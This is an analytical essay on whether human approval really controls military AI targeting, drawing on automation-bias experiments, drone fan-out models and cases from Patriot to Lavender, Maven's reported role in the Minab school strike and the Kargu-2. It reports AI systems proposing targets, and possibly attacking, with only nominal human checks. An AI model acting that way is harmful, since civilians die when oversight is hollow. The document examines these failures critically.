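Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful. The figure for cadets is based on 516 trials, close to the expected number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524), so they seem to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the AI's advice matched it. Keeping a right answer would then count as rejecting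 good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a more realistic system and a much larger military sample. According to its abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system in two experiments. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap was largest when the strike would do a lot of collateral damage. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one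 study with clear limitations.

This is strong evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a computer, but weaker evidence that they supervise one well. Suppose 70% of participants approved a strike when an officer proposed it and 60% approved the same strike when software proposed it. They would have shown aversion to the software, but if the strike was unlawful, 60% would still have made the wrong decision.

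*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an Australian study by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, found that AI labels had no clear effect. Its 81 participants, all officer cadets, controlled a simulated remote gun while watching filmed scenes of about 20 seconds. In the scenes, a stranger carrying, for example, a rifle or a camera approached friendly troops, and the cadets were allowed to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had no labels, and others had correct or incorrect labels like those produced by image-recognition software.

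Neither kind of label made a statistically significant difference to how often cadets chose correctly, but with 81 participants the study could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had also warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. Ignoring them would have protected cadets from wrong labels but also deprived them of help from correct ones. That help could have been useful in one set of clips, where cadets were much less likely to choose correctly when the stranger held a camera than when the stranger held a rifle.

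Other military studies asked people about their attitudes or reasoning. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. *Robots in the moral loop* was a field study of advice on military dilemmas. One participant wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and nobody who had a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. These answers help show how people see the machines, but someone who defers to a machine out of habit is unlikely to say so.

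### When people catch a machine's errors

The results conflict less than they seem to. The Australian cadets could see the stranger on the screen, and in the easier rounds the West Point cadets could compare the aeroplane with a guide. Both groups mostly resisted wrong advice. Holbrook's volunteers had nothing left to check, and they accepted the wrong advice. Military training may explain part of the difference, but a person who can check the evidence independently has a better chance of catching an error.

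Even Holbrook's volunteers kept some judgement. They were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. They were also less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which suggests that an operator may resist bad advice to kill more strongly than bad advice to hold fire.

A supervisor can add safety without being more accurate than the machine, as long as the two tend to make different mistakes. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 40 are wrong. An operator who rejects four out of five wrong targets and one in twenty of the right ones would stop 32 unlawful or mistaken strikes, let 8 through and turn down 48 legitimate targets. A commander might well accept that trade, since forces can often attack a legitimate target later but can never undo a strike on civilians.

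The benefit of human supervision disappears if the operator sees only the same sensor data the machine uses. When fog causes the software to mistake a tractor for a tank, a person watching the same video may make the same mistake. Information from another source, such as a report from a soldier nearby, would help more than checking the video again.

### Training, explanations and delays

The gap of about ten percentage points between West Point cadets and the public is the best available hint of what training could achieve. It doesn't isolate the effect of training, because people weren't randomly assigned to attend West Point and the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that the cadets' training made the difference.

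Horowitz and Kahn's curve also suggests that a little training could be worse than none, if a short course gives people confidence before it teaches them the machine's limits. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from a case study that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

Explanations make people more likely to accept advice, which helps only when the advice is good. In the Israeli study, more detailed information eliminated the gap between strikes proposed by software and by officers. The paper's abstract describes this as less aversion and more thoughtful evaluation. An experiment outside the military, described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, gives reason for caution. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely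 to accept an AI's recommendations, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. Teams with explanations were no more accurate than teams that saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

Displaying an adviser's confidence can help if that confidence is justified. The aeroplane experiments come closest to testing this in a military setting, though their labels described how much an adviser had been tested, not how confident it was in a particular answer. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The matched public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%).

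Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets trust machines more appropriately. Paying attention to test results is a good habit, but in this experiment the researchers had randomised the accuracy of the advice regardless of the label, so the "tested" adviser was no better than the other. A false or outdated assurance about a real weapon could mislead careful operators in the same way.

Forcing people to stop and think is promising, but nobody knows how much it would help a weapon operator. Holbrook and colleagues suggest, but did not test, requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which similar measures reduced excessive trust in AI, but the task was planning healthy meals. Making people commit to an answer first is not enough. Holbrook's volunteers did so, with as much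 time as they wanted, and most still deferred to the advice.

A different approach is to have people do part of the work without seeing the machine's conclusion. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared ways of combining people with a model on 122 difficult items, 76 of which the model had got wrong. Seeing the model's suggestions made people much more accurate on the 46 items it had got right, but brought no meaningful gain on the 76 it had got wrong. Participants who instead answered smaller questions without seeing the model's answers did not show this imbalance.

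The farmland drone's operator might count the people near a vehicle and note whether it has a gun before seeing the software's label. This would take longer than clicking yes, and whether the operator has time depends partly on how many drones they are supervising.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Engineers call the number of robots that one person can control effectively the fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to how long a robot can work without attention and how long each period of attention lasts. The usual formula is:

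FO = NT / IT + 1

FO is the fan-out. NT, the neglect time, is how long the operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. IT, the interaction time, is how long the operator takes to bring the vehicle's performance back up.

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. While it flies alone, the operator has time to attend to four others (120 / 30 = 4), so one operator can handle five drones in total. The formula assumes that the drones are alike, work independently and need attention at convenient intervals, so that the operator is always busy and no drone waits.

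Real drones do wait. One may need help while the operator is still dealing with another, or the operator may not notice that it needs help, or may take time to work out what is happening around it. A simple way to allow for this is to add the waiting time, WT, to the interaction time:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Because a drone performs poorly until someone attends to it, waiting adds to the time each cycle takes up, and the same 120 seconds of independent flight leaves time for fewer drones. If a drone waits 30 seconds each time, one person can handle three.

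| Time a drone can be left alone | Time it needs from the operator | Waiting time | Drones per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 30 seconds | None | 5 |
| 120 seconds | 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 4 |
| 120 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 3 |
| 120 seconds | 5 minutes | None | 1 |

In a simulation reported in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found that including waiting time cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and that operators' loss of situation awareness was the main source of delay. They also tested a highly automated system that used "management by exception", in which operators step in only when they object to its actions. This should have reduced the waiting, but lost awareness still cut capacity by 36%. For the five drones in the example, a 36% cut leaves about three and a 67% cut leaves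 fewer than two.

Cummings has also studied operators of the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that can be redirected in flight. A test of a simple decision aid for this task showed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve the operators' performance. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez, Cummings and colleagues had people match missiles to missions. They hypothesized that people under time pressure rely more on automation to cope with the extra work. Horowitz and Kahn's results fit this hypothesis, since their participants changed their answers about three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

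Neglect time also depends on the person. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. An operator who anxiously checks each drone every 60 seconds can handle only three (60 / 30 + 1), even if the drones could fly alone for 120 seconds. An operator who trusts them for 240 seconds could in theory handle nine, but each drone would then fly for two minutes in need of correction. Perkins and colleagues found that their model predicted fan-out better than the two most common older models, which both overestimated it.

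For weapons, the interaction time is the most questionable number in the formula. Thirty seconds might be enough to correct a drone's route, but not to judge whether a strike on a vehicle in a village would be proportionate. If that judgement takes five minutes, the operator can supervise only one drone, as the last row of the table shows. Murphy and Burke's staffing rule is even stricter and would require eleven people for five drones with one payload each.

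An average is also a poor guide to the worst moment. If all five drones find a possible target at once and each needs 30 seconds of the operator's attention, the last one waits two minutes. In that time, a car could drive two-thirds of the way across the farmland that the anti-tank drone was searching. The drones could circle while they wait, if they have enough fuel. If they instead attack unless the operator objects, the operator can't check the later targets in time to veto those attacks.

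### From volunteers to soldiers

Experiments with lay volunteers can show that a failure is possible and what makes it more likely. Everyone has limited memory and attention, so a soldier who can't check the machine's advice will probably have some of the same difficulty as Holbrook's participants. These experiments are a weaker guide to how large the effect would be among soldiers. Cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as members of the public did in the same task, and Holbrook and colleagues note that their own task does not resemble real military procedures.

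Cadets are also an imperfect substitute for operators. The West Point cadets were about 22 years old and had not yet commanded troops, and those in the study had volunteered for a small amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues would like to see the experiment repeated with sergeants, mid-career officers and other branches of the armed forces.

Two features of the experiments probably make automation bias look milder than it would be in long service. The aeroplane survey took cadets a median of 12 minutes, which is too short for them to get bored. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and an army would be unlikely to buy a system that inaccurate. If a system made one error in every hundred proposals, only about one in nine operators would encounter an error in a session of twelve proposals. Researchers would need long sessions with rare errors to find out whether people still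 catch them.

Other features of the test could exaggerate the problem. Holbrook's participants never learned whether they had been right, while a real crew may see the results of earlier strikes and learn where the machine fails. Soldiers can also often ask for another image, call a colleague or postpone the attack. The effect of danger is harder to predict, because fear and fatigue could make people rely on the machine, but responsibility for real deaths could make them more careful. People who know researchers are watching may also be more careful than they would be on an ordinary night shift.

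The participants in these experiments also decided alone, with no commander pressing them for more targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who find a hundred legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that finds fifty in a day. Even sceptical people may have much less time to review each target at that rate. Kahn and colleagues add that an army could instruct operators, through its procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who follows those instructions may approve wrong targets even without automation bias.

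## Human approval in combat

Armed forces that use targeting software usually say that a person makes the final decision to strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said so on 11 March 2026, eleven days into the US war with Iran. AI helped commanders decide faster, he said, but "the final decision is always made by a human" (Harding, *AI at war in Iran*, 2026). The Israeli military had given a similar assurance about its software in Gaza. These assurances can be compared with official inquiries, leaks and news reports about what the people approving strikes saw, how long they had and what they could still stop.

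### Patriot crews in the 2003 Iraq war

The best-documented failures involve Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, nothing fires until an operator authorises it, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it, so a human is on the loop.

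Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost nothing friendly flies. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where objects are much easier to confuse, and army guidance at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. The guidance changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to direct each step of an interception.

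On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on a Patriot crew's radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew sent the aircraft an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

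The crew relied almost entirely on the symbol and the missing reply, and both were misleading. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many models from around the world instead of the known Iraqi threat, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault that the airmen did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of IFF, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they followed the rules of engagement.

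Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Central Command's account, summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for a ballistic missile, the command centre accepted the report, and a second battery then made the same mistake. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the centre ordered the launch. Because both batteries were of the same type and were tracking the same aircraft, their agreement was weaker confirmation than the operators seem to have assumed.

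In Hawley's account, by contrast, nobody decided to fire. After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so batteries put their launchers on standby but stayed in automatic mode. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires, and the interceptor, finding no ballistic missile, homed in on the F/A-18. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the official report as saying that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", which is consistent with Hawley's account.

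A Patriot operator can still abort a missile in flight. An army board wanted to reprimand an officer for not doing so, but Central Command decided against disciplinary action. Hawley considers the board's criticism hindsight.

#### Rare errors and learned trust

Patriot did well at its main task. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none of the nine did damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two mistaken shootdowns amount to roughly one for every 20,000 friendly flights. They were also two of the eleven engagements by US Patriot units, or 18%. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even very rare misidentifications can account for a large share of the alarms, so an operator who trusts every alarm will sometimes kill allies.

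Crews had learned that trust from the army. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that earlier trials had revealed the misclassification problem, but the information never reached operators' training. That training consisted largely of what army investigators called "rote drills", and key posts tended to go to inexperienced people. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened the skills operators needed to track aircraft. Volunteers in experiments also defer to machines, but these crews had orders and habits that encouraged them to do so.

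The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and recommended giving operators more control. The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* made a similar mistake on 21 December 2024, when it fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea, but a change of mode would not have fixed the causes. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts the Navy's investigation. The crew of the first aircraft ejected, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. IFF and the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks, and people on the *Gettysburg* believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the officer on watch gave no order to hold fire.

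### Targeting software in Gaza

On 3 April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 published *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), which reported that the Israeli army had used a decision-support system of that name to propose people as targets, marking tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* describes two other systems that +972 reported on: Habsora, which proposed buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when people marked by Lavender went home, often to their families.

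Officers had to approve Lavender's targets. One source, quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), said they normally spent about "20 seconds" on each before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male. Another, quoted by Common Dreams, put the time at "just a few seconds". According to these accounts, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt the software's lists, without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence or find out why a person had been listed.

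The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives the reported error rate as 10%. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 1,000 targets in about five and a half hours, and about 100 of them would be mistakes. Checking that the target was male would catch the error if the software had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a male teacher or taxi driver as a militant. The officer could stop any of these strikes by refusing approval, but the check gave them almost no reason to do so.

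The Israeli military replied that the software's output was only advisory and that humans still made the key decisions. This is largely consistent with the claims, because an officer who approves after 20 seconds has formally made the decision. The dispute is over whether anyone independently checked the evidence. The claims come from anonymous insiders, and outsiders would need the military's records to test them. The 20-second figure is one person's description of normal practice early in the war, not a measured average.

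In the Israeli experiment described earlier, personnel were more reluctant to approve strikes proposed by software than strikes proposed by intelligence officers. This does not refute the +972 sources' accounts, because a sceptical officer may still approve a target quickly if the policy is to accept the list.

### Targeting software in the Iran war

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times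 what had been possible before. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

The software's contribution to each decision is much less clear. A Central Command spokesman, quoted by Jewish World Review, said that AI helped to initially screen data so that analysts could concentrate on verification. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude, an Anthropic language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure does not show how many suggestions people rejected. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautioned in March that it was unclear exactly how, and how much, US forces were using such tools.

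The totals don't show how long people spent on each target either. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams can work at once, and planners may have prepared some of the target files before the war.

#### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing mostly children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

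Michigan Public (2026) reports that the school had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but that a wall had separated it from the base since sometime between 2013 and 2016. Air Force Times adds that the school was active on social media and had its own website. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database. According to The Decoder, which cites the *Los Angeles Times* and *The New York Times*, staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and the imagery they used was seven years old.

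People choose a Tomahawk's target before launch. If the reports are right, the people who targeted the Iranian school probably had a file that still described the site as a naval facility. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers who didn't compare old and new satellite images would have had little reason to doubt the file. Someone could have removed the school from the target list at any time before launch, but nobody who approved the strike seems to have known it was a school.

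Accounts differ on how much the software was to blame. Semafor's sources blamed people, while Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site. A partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), lists overreliance on AI among the causes that Pentagon investigators identified, along with outdated imagery, flawed intelligence and staff cuts. Both accounts could be true if the software passed on an old error and busy staff did not check it. People have made this kind of mistake without AI, as when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

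The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this is not an official finding. There is good evidence that US missiles hit the school, because no other country in the conflict is known to operate Tomahawks, according to Just Security. The evidence that the target data was outdated is also fairly strong, because several news organisations reported it independently. It is still unknown what Maven displayed, who approved the strike and how long they took.

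By September, Central Command had tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Software might well have detected the wall by comparing recent satellite images with old ones, but if it had relied on the same outdated database, it would have repeated the mistake and made it seem more authoritative.

Better data can help people avoid harming civilians, so faster targeting does not necessarily harm more of them. But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the US military's early use of AI targeting in Somalia reduced harm.

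### Ukrainian drones that lose their link

In Ukraine, jamming can cut the radio link that carries a drone's video to its pilot and the pilot's commands back. Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack without that link. The pilot finds a vehicle on the video and marks it, and onboard software then tracks that part of the image and steers the drone towards it.

The pilot sees through the drone's camera and can turn the drone away until the link fails. If the link fails 500 metres from a target vehicle and the drone flies at 25 metres a second, nobody can control it for the last 20 seconds, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. The time the pilot has to choose the target before the link fails varies from flight to flight.

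This is still a strike on a target that a person picked, so it falls outside the ICRC's analysis of autonomous weapons. But if the software loses sight of the vehicle behind trees, the drone could give up, dive at the vehicle's last known position or look for another vehicle. If it looks for another, it is selecting a target, and the pilot's approval does not cover whatever it hits. Such a search becomes more useful the further away the link fails. If the link fails at five kilometres, the drone has more than three minutes left to fly.

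Chatham House reports that both sides use AI for "data processing and target selection". Its example is a 2025 statement by Ukraine's deputy defence minister that AI was analysing more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month to identify targets and map them. This shows AI supporting human decisions, but it is not evidence that drones in flight attack targets no pilot has chosen. The Swedish trial in January 2026 showed that a small drone can choose a target itself, but on a test range. The evidence that software helps people find targets in Ukraine is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it chooses targets for them.

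Jamming also makes the practice hard to investigate. It cuts the video link, and the explosion destroys the drone's own records. Unless another drone films the strike, even the pilot may never find out what the first one hit.

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer recognised in the Minab strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. In both cases, a person approves a strike using information that may no longer be true when the weapon arrives. The information was years out of date in Minab, but may be seconds out of date when a drone is jammed.

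### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known account of an attack without an operator is in a March 2021 report by a UN panel of experts on Libya. The panel described fighting in 2020, when forces of the UN-backed government pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. Rešlová reprints the relevant paragraphs in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on an ICRC website.

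The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons' programming let them attack without a data link to an operator.

This shows that the panel believed such weapons took part in the pursuit and were set up to attack without a link, but not that any particular strike happened that way. The word "or" leaves open which weapon hit which target, and a drone that can attack without a link may still have had one. The paragraphs don't identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2, and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the report does not say for certain that such weapons killed people. In context, the report's phrase "significant casualties"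 refers to Pantsir air-defence systems, though some readers took it to mean Haftar's soldiers.

Outside experts interpret the passage differently. In an article from The Verge that Rešlová reprints, Zachary Kallenborn considers autonomous use "heavily" implied, while Jack McDonald of King's College London accepts that the Kargu-2 could be used that way but doubts that anyone knows whether it was. The manufacturer, STM, had a commercial reason to promote the drone and had advertised on-board machine learning for attacking vehicles and people. After the UN report came out, STM had a diplomatic reason to deny that the drone could strike autonomously, and Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021) reports that it did.

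Nobody outside the operation knows what an operator saw, how long any decision took or whether someone could have called the drone off. If the drone had no data link to an operator, the last chance to stop it was at launch. Kallenborn points out that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether it is flying autonomously or under manual control. Wreckage and eyewitness accounts are therefore unlikely to show which mode was in use, though mission data or crew testimony might.

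### Why practice differs from the principle

Jamming takes away both a person's ability to stop a weapon and the information they need to decide whether to stop it. Broken equipment has the same effect. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked adequate communications, and the *Gettysburg* had lost its data link for about three hours earlier on the evening it shot down a US Navy F/A-18.

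The need for speed is a good excuse in some of these cases but not in others. An operator has only a minute to respond to a missile heading for a radar, and even Hawley accepts that mass missile attacks call for a high level of automation. But a school does not move, and there is usually time for a second analyst to review a strike on a suspected militant asleep at home. Commanders in Gaza and Iran had reasons to hurry, such as surprise and the chance that a target would move, but they largely set the pace themselves. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), says the systems mainly serve to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

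A large number of targets can shorten the review each one gets, even when no single decision is urgent. If 20 analysts each spend an hour per target, they can review 200 in a ten-hour shift. If new software proposes 2,000 targets a day, the office must hire 180 more analysts, leave nine-tenths of the proposals unused, or cut each review to six minutes. The first option is expensive, and the second makes the software look wasted. The third doesn't require anyone to announce a change of policy, because a person still approves every target.

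Commanders can make people more likely to take the easiest option, which is to approve. Michigan Public reports that shortly after the Iran war began, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, criticised "stupid rules of engagement" and said they interfered with winning. There is no public evidence that this remark affected the Minab strike, but an analyst who wants to delay a strike by a day has a harder time arguing for it under such a leader. In Patriot units, the pressure to approve came through training, and in Gaza, if the sources are right, it came through blanket permission to use the list.

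Finally, almost anything can pass for human control. Hawley reports that US air defences have had to operate under "positive human control" for about 20 years, but that nobody has clearly defined the term and officials consider the requirement met even by little more than "a warm body" at the controls. This makes it easier to give in to the other pressures, because an army can cut its reviews from an hour to 20 seconds and still claim that humans are in control.

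### Failures of the principle and failures to follow it

Sometimes a strike is wrong even though a person approved it as the rules require. In other cases, nobody approves the strike, or the person approving it doesn't exercise the judgement that officials claim. Stricter enforcement helps only in those cases.

| Case | Did a person approve the strike? | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Yes, by the British account | The principle, because the crew followed the rules |
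| F/A-18, 2003 | Yes, according to Central Command; not knowingly, according to Hawley | The principle in the first version, compliance in the second |
| Lavender | Yes, often in seconds, according to +972's sources | Compliance, if "key decisions" implies a real check |
| Minab school | Probably | The principle, if reviewers followed procedure; otherwise compliance |
| Ukrainian drone that loses its link | Yes, if it hits the object the pilot marked | Nothing, unless the drone switches targets or the scene changes |
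| Kargu-2 | Unknown | Unknown |

The Tornado shootdown is the clearest failure of the principle of human approval. The Patriot crew had the authority to hold fire and a minute to think, and they followed their rule. Requiring their approval could not protect the aircraft when the display, the codes and their training all supported firing. Lavender, as the sources describe it, is closer to a failure to comply with the principle, because the army could have required a longer review of the intelligence but did not.

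These cases overstate how often approval fails, because people investigate disasters much more often than strikes that someone sensibly refused. The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third F/A-18 that night but did not fire on it. Armed forces seldom publish how many proposed targets their staff reject, or why. Without such figures, outsiders cannot calculate how many wrong strikes human approval prevents, or check a ministry's claims about its human safeguards.

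## The case for moving human decisions before launch

People who approve strikes in seconds often lack the time or information to catch a mistake. An alternative is to rely more on decisions people make hours or days before launch. M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued for this in the engineering magazine Technology and Society in 2019. Cummings proposed replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification".

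### Cummings's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. People who choose or supervise attacks under time pressure make many mistakes.
2. The most meaningful human decision about a strike is therefore the earlier one: which targets to attack, and under what conditions.
3. People can certify that decision, and investigators can later trace it to a person.
4. A weapon may identify targets by itself only if tests prove that it does so better than people in similar circumstances.

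The claim about time pressure comes partly from experience. Even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and react. A pilot can call off a bombing run on seeing civilians, but must also keep the aircraft in position and watch for enemy missiles. Drone operators are out of danger, but they too have to absorb a lot of information quickly. Cummings doubts that people in these positions have meaningful control, even if they can abort the attack.

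Certification would happen in two layers. In the strategic layer, a senior official certifies that a target is lawful and states the conditions under which it remains so. In the design layer, tests must show that the weapon is more likely than a human to find and engage such a target successfully, and that it responds to changing events within the rules of engagement. Cummings thinks a Tomahawk missile already passes for fixed, well-mapped buildings, but that these make up only a small share of targets. For moving targets, a weapon would have to be "significantly better" than people and have strong protection against hacking. If a weapon ever met that standard, Cummings believes armed forces would be obliged to use it.

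"Certification" therefore covers both approving a target, which depends on intelligence about one place at one time, and approving a weapon, which depends on tests of how it behaves in many places. Cummings's own two cases show that good evidence for one approval is no substitute for evidence for the other.

### The Black Hawks and the embassy

On 14 April 1994, two US F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on an American radar aircraft had given the Black Hawks permission to enter the zone, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighters did not know this. According to Cummings, one government investigation found that 130 human errors contributed to the accident.

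The organisation had failed before the pilots had to decide anything, though Cummings presents the case as one of people misidentifying a moving target under pressure. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, notes that the Air Force's inquiry focused on command and control problems, including gaps in what individuals knew.

Under Cummings's rule, no weapon available in 1994 could have replaced the pilots. A future weapon that distinguished Black Hawks from Hinds more reliably than a pilot might well not have fired, even without the missing message. But if its approved target had been "any helicopter without clearance", it would have needed the information the pilots lacked. To prevent the accident in that case, certification would have had to cover the radar aircraft, its crew's procedures and the communications between everyone involved.

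In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency about 500 yards away. The attack was planned, so the people who chose the target were not reacting to a sudden threat.

According to the CIA director's testimony, the error began when officers tried to find the agency's headquarters from its street address. Their maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997, did not show the headquarters or the embassy's correct location. An intelligence officer then estimated the headquarters' position with a navigation technique that the US military teaches for locating distant objects. An official explained in the *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* that the embassy had moved in 1996, but the database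 that might have exposed the mistake did not show the move. Tenet (1999) admitted in *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy* that the CIA had no procedural guidelines for its officers involved in targeting.

After the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, deputy defence secretary John Hamre (1999) told Congress that "we had the target located in the wrong building". A better weapon would still have hit the embassy. Certification could have helped only in the strategic layer, for example by requiring two independent sources for the location and a check on their age. The same requirement might have saved the school in Minab, since targeting staff apparently relied on old imagery.

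### Deciding early and knowing less

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) gives the fullest defence of Cummings. He argues that most biases come from fast, automatic reasoning, which people in combat can hardly avoid. Those who program and activate a weapon usually have more time. They are also less tired, frightened and angry than soldiers in a fight, and they don't have to watch a screen for hours in case something goes wrong.

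Heller adds that supervisors sometimes do harm by trusting a machine too little. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after ignoring combat system data showing that the aircraft was climbing, not descending towards them.

Heller is probably right that people reason better before a battle, but they know less then about what will be near the target when the weapon arrives. Planning isn't always calm, and an analyst preparing targets at the pace of the Iran war may be as hurried as a pilot.

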